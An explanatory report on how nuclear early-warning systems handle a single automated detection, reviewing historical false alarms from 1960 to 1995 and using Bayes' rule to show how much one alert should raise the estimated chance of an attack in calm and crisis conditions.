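# How to weigh a single automated detection in early-warning and nuclear command systems

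## How does a detection reach the people who must decide?

An early-warning system is the network of sensors, computers and command posts a country uses to learn of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s to watch for Soviet bombers, and in 1970 it launched the first of a long series of satellites that could detect missile exhaust. Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 includes more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. Other nuclear states have their own systems, but the American one is the best documented.

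The chain starts with a detection, which is a machine's report that a sensor signal matches something it was built to find, such as a missile launch. A detection that relies on one sensor, one model or one processing chain is a single-source detection, however many screens or reports repeat it. Ballistic missile warning usually starts with a single-source detection, because satellites can detect a launch minutes before any radar can. Even when two satellites detect the same plume, one ground station normally combines their data into a single report.

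### From the rocket motor to the command post

A long-range ballistic missile burns its motors for only the first few minutes of flight, when infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust. The Defense Support Program satellites watched for this exhaust for half a century, until the US Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado run their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, which has sensors in two kinds of orbit. A first group of low-orbit satellites should begin supplying missile warning and tracking in 2027 (Smith, 2026, *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*).

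Heat alone is weak evidence of a launch, so computers compare the signal with those of earlier launches. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, divides the work into three steps in a 2011 instruction. Hayes (2026) examines the redacted text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but it remains an unusually detailed public description of the process. STRATCOM uses "detection" to mean picking out an event from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and heading whether it threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to command centers by computer link or by voice.

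Radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed high enough for their beams to reach it. They track the object itself, whose motor may have burned out by then, and computers use the track to predict where it will land. The main American warning radars are in Massachusetts, California, Alaska, North Dakota and Greenland, and the British operate another at Fylingdales. Because a radar echo and a heat signal are different physical effects, the military wants both before it treats an attack as confirmed, a requirement it calls dual phenomenology. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The U.S. Space Force applies the same limit to radar data in a companion directive.

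Satellite and radar crews send their data to missile warning centers and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command. Officers there judge whether North America is under threat and pass that judgment to the president, the defense secretary, the Canadian prime minister and senior commanders.

### How much of the half hour is left

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. The table shows how Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, broke down that time for a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

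| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite registers the plume and transmits the data to command posts |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
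| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, confers and decides |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it and crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has at most seven minutes to decide. If the radar data arrive at the late end of Blair's range, only two minutes remain once this second kind of evidence is available. These times assume that nothing goes wrong. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

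The order of events matters most for a single-source detection. In Blair's account, the president gets the call, and may well have heard the response options, before any radar has contributed. Saltini and colleagues describe a safer sequence, in which the American system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, or with STRATCOM's instruction, which allows a sensor system or its operator to notify command centers of anything that looks like a launch. An Air Force officer writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) gave an account that fits these sources better. He wrote that nothing significant happens until a second source verifies the satellite's report, except where there is "early, substantial single-source evidence". So the military expects confirmation before it takes major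 action, but leaders may hear of the threat well before then.

The deadline at minute 17 applies only to launch on warning, which means firing the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them. In the same timeline, American submarines start firing at 35 to 40 minutes, after the first explosions, and bombers release their cruise missiles eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. A president who lets minute 17 pass loses that option, and perhaps many of the land-based missiles, but can still retaliate with other forces.

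A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts how the Pentagon rang William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. Odom told his superior afterwards that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Detection and assessment had already taken up the rest of the flight time, and no one had yet briefed the president.

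### Three conferences

The people in this chain talk by telephone conference, and the level of the conference determines who is on the line. The fullest public description of the arrangement is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated two false alerts from June 1980.

The lowest level was the missile display conference, which linked duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that center's backup in Maryland. Officers routinely held these conferences for foreign test launches and ambiguous signals, and even when someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. They assessed the data until NORAD's commander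 judged whether it showed a threat to North America, which ended the conference.

If he thought a threat possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could direct preliminary steps to help forces survive an attack. Even a routine launch could lead to a conference. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, as it often did, but the "fan" of one of them (the area where its track suggested it might land) included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon then convened the conference, according to Odom (1980) in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, and only the predicted landing area made the event look threatening.

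At the top was the missile attack conference, which added all the senior officials, including the president. By October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported, nobody had convened one for a real event, but officials had rehearsed it. Records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that NORAD's commander would start the call and the most senior person on it would decide whether the situation required the president. Carter took part in a rehearsal in October 1977 and found more than 20 people on the line. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered a cacophony of voices and Carter asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. The White House then asked for fewer participants. Only this level could lead to nuclear use, because that requires the president's explicit authorization, as the Department of Defense still states in its handbook on nuclear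 matters.

Some actions came before any of this. On 3 June 1980, shortly after false launches appeared on his display, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Starting engines is a protective step, a reversible action that helps forces survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the order, arguing that aircraft have very few minutes to escape. They also recorded that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the response to the threat assessment conference, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

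At least some of the conference names have changed since. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction mentions a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, which, judging by their names, appear to be successors to the lower two levels. Blair, writing in 2019, refers to the call with the president as an emergency conference. The procedure he describes is also looser than the 1980 one, because STRATCOM's commander might begin by phoning the president directly, even on a cell phone.

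### Why a sensitive detector raises false alarms

A false alarm is a detection when no attack is under way, and a miss is an attack that goes undetected. False alarms include cases where a computer classifies sunlight as a rocket motor and cases where a real test launch looks like the start of an attack, as happened in March 1980. STRATCOM's category of "false report" is narrower, covering reports of events that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected all the way to their targets.

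Missed launches and false alarms trade off against each other. Suppose engineers score every infrared signal from 0 to 10 by how much it resembles a missile launch, and that real launches score from 5 to 10 while harmless sources such as fires and glare score from 0 to 7. If the engineers set the alarm threshold at 5, they will catch every launch, along with every harmless signal that scores between 5 and 7. If they raise the threshold above 7, the false alarms stop, but any launch that scores between 5 and 7 goes unreported. No threshold avoids both errors as long as the two ranges overlap. Moving the threshold doesn't change the overlap, but a better sensor can shrink it.

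Real warning systems also have to balance missed launches against false alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss any launch, so officers were constantly evaluating signals that turned out to be harmless. STRATCOM's instruction treats the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable but adds that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Newer detection software, including machine learning, can change how well the system separates launches from other signals, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

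*Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (Turner, 1969), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research center, proposed matching the level of warning to the level of response. A low-level warning might put forces on alert, and an intermediate one might scramble bombers. These levels could tolerate some false warnings because the consequences of a mistake are bearable. Only the highest level would trigger a launch on warning, and the chance of a false warning at that level would have to be "vanishingly small".

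Turner also doubted that it was worth raising the probability of detecting an attack from 0.95 to 0.99. He argued that this would add little deterrence, since an enemy willing to attack at the lower probability would probably attack at the higher one too. That seems right about deterrence, but it is less reassuring for a bomber crew, whose survival depends on the warning arriving.

The US military has in effect adopted different thresholds for different users. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, STRATCOM's instruction prioritizes speed and explicitly accepts more false reports, because troops lose very little by taking cover unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, it requires unambiguous warning. Hayes points out that the two warning services aren't completely separate, because both use the same satellites and ground stations. In peacetime, an operator in the regional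 service must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce that to one.

### One satellite on seven displays

In 1980 the satellites sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four command posts. One of them, NORAD, also analyzed the data and sent its results to the other three. If one satellite mistook a patch of glare for a launch at sea, the mistake could appear on seven displays, four fed directly and three through NORAD. An officer in Nebraska whose two displays agreed could conclude that the computers and communication lines were probably working, but he would have no more evidence that the satellite was right, because the detection still came from a single source.

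Comparing the direct feed with the one from NORAD does help when the fault occurs after the data leave the sensors. In June 1980, the false launches appeared only on the circuit from NORAD and not on the direct displays, which was one reason officers dismissed them within minutes. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers to compare the two feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber force.

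Repeated reports can also inflate the missile count. STRATCOM sends reports of an event over several communication paths at once so that at least one gets through, and the receiving software must delete the copies. The 2011 instruction calls it a "double release" when a unit reports one missile under two track numbers, and requires the unit to cancel one immediately. Turner recognized the danger in 1969. In the system he modeled, the decision to send a warning depended partly on the estimated size of the attack, so counting one missile twice could be enough to trigger the warning.

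## How often have nuclear warning systems been wrong, and why?

In 1979, American warning officers met about every five days to evaluate a detection that might have been a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 of these missile display conferences that year and 69 in the first half of 1980. Officers classed another 1,544 conferences as routine in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980.

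Four times in those 18 months, officers went up a level to a threat assessment conference. They never went on to a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater gave these causes:

- **3 October 1979:** a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false launch report.
- **9 November 1979:** simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer system.
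- **15 March 1980:** the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the predicted landing area of one of them included part of North America.
- **3 June 1980:** a chip failed in a computer that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts.

Each conference had a different kind of cause: a real object that a sensor misread, test data that a computer treated as real, a real launch that threatened nobody, and a failed component. The well-known false alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995 fit the same categories.

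### The counts from 1977 to 1984

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, printed NORAD's figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
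| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences, and there was no attack. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference.

The zeros after 1980 are also limited evidence that the system had become more reliable. Marsh wrote that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, but she counted a false alarm only if it led to a threat assessment conference. By then NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, so a fault that once led to a conference might no longer do so. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of 1985 testimony by GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports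 that false events were still occurring.

Even the count of six may be too low. On 21 June 1978, NORAD spent seven minutes on a threat assessment call before tracing the alarm to a computer mistake at the North Dakota radar. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described it as the third such call that year, but NORAD's table lists only two for all of 1978.

Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages that came from its own computers and communication equipment. Its spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater that such messages might occur two or three times a year. For 1984, NORAD reported 2,988 routine conferences and 153 on possible threats. The number on possible threats fell that year for the first time since 1977. The published figures seem to end with 1984.

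### The moon, a rocket body and sunlight on clouds

On 5 October 1960, NORAD's new radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and reported them as a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the reported certainty at 99.9 percent.

A radar measures distance by timing how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. A computer designed for much closer objects can match the echo to the wrong pulse and calculate a distance of only a few thousand kilometers. The 99.9 percent figure presumably measured how well the echoes fitted the pattern of an attack, and it could not have accounted for a source that the designers had overlooked.

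There was little to check the radar against. The second radar of the same type, in Alaska, became fully operational only in September 1961, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NORAD Selected Chronology*, and the first Defense Support Program satellite did not reach orbit until 1970. However, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations, which made an attack less likely. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with a commentary, adds only that officers quickly understood the report was false. It is unclear how many minutes that took or whether any forces took protective steps.

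The Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979, which woke William Odom at four in the morning, is better documented. Odom (1979) told his superior the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should then have started a higher-level call to bring in the defense secretary, the national security adviser and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but decided not to, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Part of the deciding evidence was therefore that nothing had exploded, and such evidence always comes too late for launch on warning.

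Hart and Goldwater stated the cause as a fact, but investigators had been much less sure at the time. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was "still undetermined". A falling Soviet space object had come to seem less likely, partly because the radar's software should have been able to tell one from a missile, and nobody had found a malfunction. Odom thought investigators might never know the cause. The senators may have had better information a year later, but they did not mention the earlier doubts.

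The Soviet alarm of 1983 also began with a sensor that misread something real. Soviet engineers had tried to prevent this kind of error. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that American satellites looked down at the whole Earth, while the Soviet Oko satellites watched the edge of the planet, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that shallow angle, sunlight reflected from clouds also had to pass through more of the atmosphere, which should have weakened it. But shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible toward the sensor. The system, in service for only about a year, reported several missile launches.

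Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and he could not have launched missiles himself. His reasoning is known only from his own press interviews. By Forden's account, Petrov thought no attacker would start a war with just five missiles, so he did not send the warning up the chain. His training had led him to expect a massive strike. Forden also suggests that the Soviet command may have been unwilling to start a war on data from a new system. If so, the warning might not have led to a launch even if Petrov had sent it up the chain. Soviet records that could settle the question remain closed.

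Petrov correctly judged the alarm false because the satellites showed fewer missiles than he expected in a real attack. Forden's account mentions no other sensor that contradicted the satellites. Forden points out that if the same glare had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. He estimates that the alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes, and he mentions no protective steps.

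### Test data on a live display

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The attack looked realistic because it was an exercise scenario that had somehow moved from a test onto the live warning display.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memorandum to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them showed nothing and the warning satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the threat assessment conference concluded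 that the warning was false.

According to a headline summary by the National Security Archive, NORAD instead concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This conflicts with Brown's memorandum and with what NORAD officers told Senator Hart the following month. They said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

At least ten fighter aircraft took off during the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Kimball (2019) wrote 40 years later that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Forden says only that the underground launch centers for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert and no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had an interest in making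 the episode sound contained, but he wrote within two weeks of it and had access to the people involved. Kimball's account contradicts Brown's, but Forden's is compatible with it because launch crews can receive a warning without changing their alert level.

The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts, including Forden's, repeat this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test its computers, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request was turned down for lack of funds.

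According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a volume of State Department records, Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the alarm was "a serious mistake" that someone should have reported to him immediately. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, complained that it was impossible to tell from Brown's explanation what had happened.

Brown had also assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Within four months, test data entered the system as real data twice more, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, during a test of a West Coast radar that was not yet operational, a computer treated a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator at the satellite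 ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as if it were live. Officers immediately recognized both errors, and no forces reacted. Unlike in the November test, the organizers of the 6 March test had notified all the users 72 hours in advance.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD's computers constantly sent a message to the other command posts to show that the communication lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a message might report 002 or 200 missiles instead of 000. Both the numbers that changed and the command posts that received the errors were random.

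At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of any launch. The NORAD staff could not see the error because they had no display of the messages their own computers were sending.

The duty controller at Strategic Air Command had bomber crews start their engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed in their aircraft. Soon the display showed missiles again, this time intercontinental ones launched from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

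Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, and Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: none of the sensors had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The randomness of the fault made it easier to recognize. In November the displays had shown a coherent attack, and officers had to rely more on the fact that the sensors had detected no missiles.

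Ending the alarm took longer than recognizing it as false. The timeline in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), implies that about half an hour passed between the first false reports and the end of the threat assessment conference. The Pentagon duty officer had convened the conference largely to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it also triggered further protective steps, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post moved into position for takeoff but stayed on the ground. Missile launch crews received preliminary warnings, according to Forden. No fighters took off this time.

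NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error and find the fault. When the false missiles reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June, bomber crews still started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers resolved this alarm without a threat assessment conference, and that the president's airborne command post did not move. Budura also lists a smaller version of the same problem on 28 May, which the public did not learn about until the National Security Archive published the records in 2012.

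The faulty chip is the accepted explanation, though some uncertainty remains. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, but Hart and Goldwater wrote that the error had been reproduced on 6 June. Both statements can be true if later tests did not reproduce the error. The engineers' final analysis still identified the chip as the cause, after several laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins.

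A single chip could have this effect only because of how NORAD had designed the system around it. The test message looked like an attack warning, and no one at NORAD could see it go out. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) placed the blame more broadly, on poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's mission. According to Hart and Goldwater, one reason the computers were inadequate was that the Air Force had conceived the system in 1968 and brought it into use only in 1979, under the same purchasing rules that applied to payroll computers. NORAD has since changed the test message and the procedures for acting on it.

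The June alarm also seems to be the source of a story that many accounts place in November. According to Robert Gates, a later CIA director, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary dates this to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because the November alarm began in the morning, while the June one began at 2:26 a.m., and Odom is known to have monitored the June conference call. The number 2,200 also contains only 2s and zeros, like the numbers the faulty chip produced. The figure of 250 doesn't fit that pattern, so Gates's version may be inexact in other ways too.

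### Real launches that threatened no one

Sometimes the sensors correctly detect a missile or rocket, but people or computers misjudge its purpose or destination. The Kuril Islands launches of March 1980 were a mild case. The threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, until officers determined that the missiles would land on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. Even so, Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started rolling as the conference opened, according to Odom. Accounts differ on the number of missiles, with Odom mentioning two and Hart and Goldwater four.

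A Norwegian rocket launch on 25 January 1995 caused more alarm. Norwegian and American scientists launched the large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 930 miles on a path that led away from Russia. The organizers had notified Russia in advance, but the rocket looked to Russian radar operators like an American Trident missile, fired from a submarine to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack.

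The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his "nuclear football" for the first time. This device lets a Russian president follow events and talk to his military advisers. Forden describes no other protective steps and again estimates that the incident probably lasted less than ten minutes.

Forden's account of the danger is hard to reconcile with his own evidence. He writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack, but he also explains that Russian satellites were still monitoring the American missile fields around the clock in 1995, and he infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack. That inference is reasonable, though the satellites could not have ruled out an attack by submarines. The device's activation shows that the warning reached Yeltsin and that he took it seriously, but not that he was about to order a launch.

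### How close did the false alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They argued that people had evaluated the data at every stage and that only people could order a response. Sending crews to their bombers did not automatically lead to an attack, which would have required many more steps by senior leaders. Defenders of land-based missiles still use their report to make this case. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, cites it against critics who say that false warnings make those missiles dangerous.

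In 1985, officials from GAO, Congress's auditing agency, used stronger language than the senators had, testifying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Their testimony doesn't strictly contradict the senators' statement about nuclear war, because a premature reaction could be something less, such as bombers taking off on a false warning.

Some officials in the Carter administration doubted that the military should judge its own performance. Days after the June alarms, Odom's *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, had written after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency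 about them.

He was responding to a complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had told Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom took the complaint less seriously, and in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* he called it the opening shot of a propaganda campaign. Brezhnev may well have wanted to embarrass Carter, but his concern could also have been sincere, since the Soviet government repeated it in private a month later.

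The most substantial criticism came from Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes. Sagan pointed out that the same faults could have had worse results at another time, such as during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A test of that kind, the Kuril Islands launches, took place between the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Officers could dismiss the false missiles produced by the failed chip because the sensors had detected nothing. That would have been harder if the chip had failed on the evening of the Kuril launches.

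Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had decided that the June data were wrong. They asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that came after stray data. People who have just dismissed a false warning might be slow to believe a true one.

On the American evidence, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not come close to causing a nuclear launch. Officers doubted the data within minutes, and no one asked the president to decide anything. But those officers worked in peacetime, and properly functioning sensors contradicted the two most serious alarms.

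The Soviet case of 1983 is more worrying because the error was in the satellite system itself and came at a time of serious tension. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review from 1990 concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The review dealt with the wider war scare and does not show that Petrov's superiors would have launched, but it does suggest that they might have been readier to believe a warning than their American counterparts had been in 1980.

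### Gaps in the record

Most publicly documented false alarms are American ones from 1977 to 1984, because NORAD released counts for those years and archivists later obtained many of the documents. This does not mean American systems are worse than others, since the Soviet Union published no comparable counts and neither Russia nor China has done so since. The 1983 alarm is known mainly because Petrov talked to journalists, and the 1995 alarm because Yeltsin mentioned it himself. Nobody outside those governments knows how many similar cases stayed secret.

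The American record is also incomplete. The National Security Archive says it is not yet known whether significant incidents occurred between the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the networking of NORAD's computers in the 1970s. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts, but the public counts do not separate equipment failures from other events. One of his studies of command and control, written for a congressional research office, was so highly classified that the National Security Archive (2019) could not find a copy.

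These gaps make it impossible to calculate a reliable false alarm rate for today's systems. The sensors, computers and rules for convening a conference have also changed since 1984. The record contains almost no evidence of how often a warning system would miss a nuclear missile attack, because no country has launched one.

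## How much should one detection change the estimate that an attack is under way?

None of the 999 American conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983 concerned a real attack. An officer who assumed that the next detection was also false would almost certainly be right, but an officer who always assumed this would dismiss the first sign of a real attack. Officers need a way to combine the record of false alarms with the signal on the screen and what is happening in the world that day.

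Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much one detection should change the estimated probability of an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) applies the rule to the American nuclear command system. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck treat a probability as a degree of belief, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks from which to calculate a frequency.

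### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write P(attack) for the prior probability, which is how likely an attack seemed before the detection arrived, and P(attack | signal) for the probability once the signal is known. There are two ways to calculate the chance that an attack and a signal occur together, and they must agree:

P(attack | signal) × P(signal) = P(signal | attack) × P(attack)

The same equation holds with "no attack" in place of "attack". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(signal) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

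P(attack | signal) / P(no attack | signal) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(signal | attack) / P(signal | no attack)]

The odds of an attack after a detection (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the detection if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 means the detection is no evidence either way.

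People easily confuse P(signal | attack) with P(attack | signal). The Thule radar's 99.9 percent figure in 1960 presumably referred only to the first, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator, P(signal | no attack), depends on how often something harmless, such as the moon, produces the same signal.

The details of a signal also affect how much it should change the estimate. The five missiles reported to Petrov gave a low likelihood ratio, because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few. The realism of NORAD's displays in November 1979 added little to the ratio, because stray exercise data would look just as realistic.

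### The same alert in calm and in crisis

Officers held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. Suppose that is a typical year's number of false alerts, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the sensors never miss an attack. In 1,000 such years there would be 78,000 false alerts and one real one, so the chance that a given alert is real would be about 1 in 78,000.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of an attack on a given day are about 1 to 365,000. An alert is certain on a day with an attack and has roughly a 21 percent chance on a day without one, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.7. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 78,000 that an attack is under way. Using an hour instead of a day would shrink the prior odds and raise the likelihood ratio by the same factor, so the result would not change.

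Threat assessment conferences were much rarer, with four in 18 months. The likelihood ratio for a day with one is therefore about 137, and the chance that one of these conferences concerns a real attack is about 1 in 2,700. Some of that extra weight comes from the officers, who had already thrown out the weaker signals, so a single detection that nobody has examined deserves less weight.

Now suppose there is a crisis and the chance of an attack is 1 percent per day. The table shows how the result changes with this prior and with crisis priors of 0.1 and 10 percent per day.

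| Chance of attack that day, before the alert | After a display conference on a possible threat | After a threat assessment conference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365,000 (calm) | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 58% |
| 10% | 34% | 94% |

The same alert that officers could almost ignore in an ordinary week has a 58 percent chance of being real in a crisis where the prior chance of attack is 1 percent per day. But nobody can measure that prior. One way to judge whether it is reasonable is to calculate what it implies over a whole crisis. American forces spent 30 days at a raised alert level during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a 1 percent chance per day over 30 days gives a 26 percent chance of an attack.

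The prior can also change during the crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a "multiplier" effect in which each side's fear of what the other fears makes a surprise attack more likely (1958, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*). False alarms may also become more common if both sides move their forces and hold more exercises. If false alarms tripled, the 58 percent estimate would fall to about 31 percent.

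The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair on how NORAD took a crisis into account. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning intelligence about whether an attack is likely. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so if strategic intelligence was already positive in a crisis, a single sensor could be enough.

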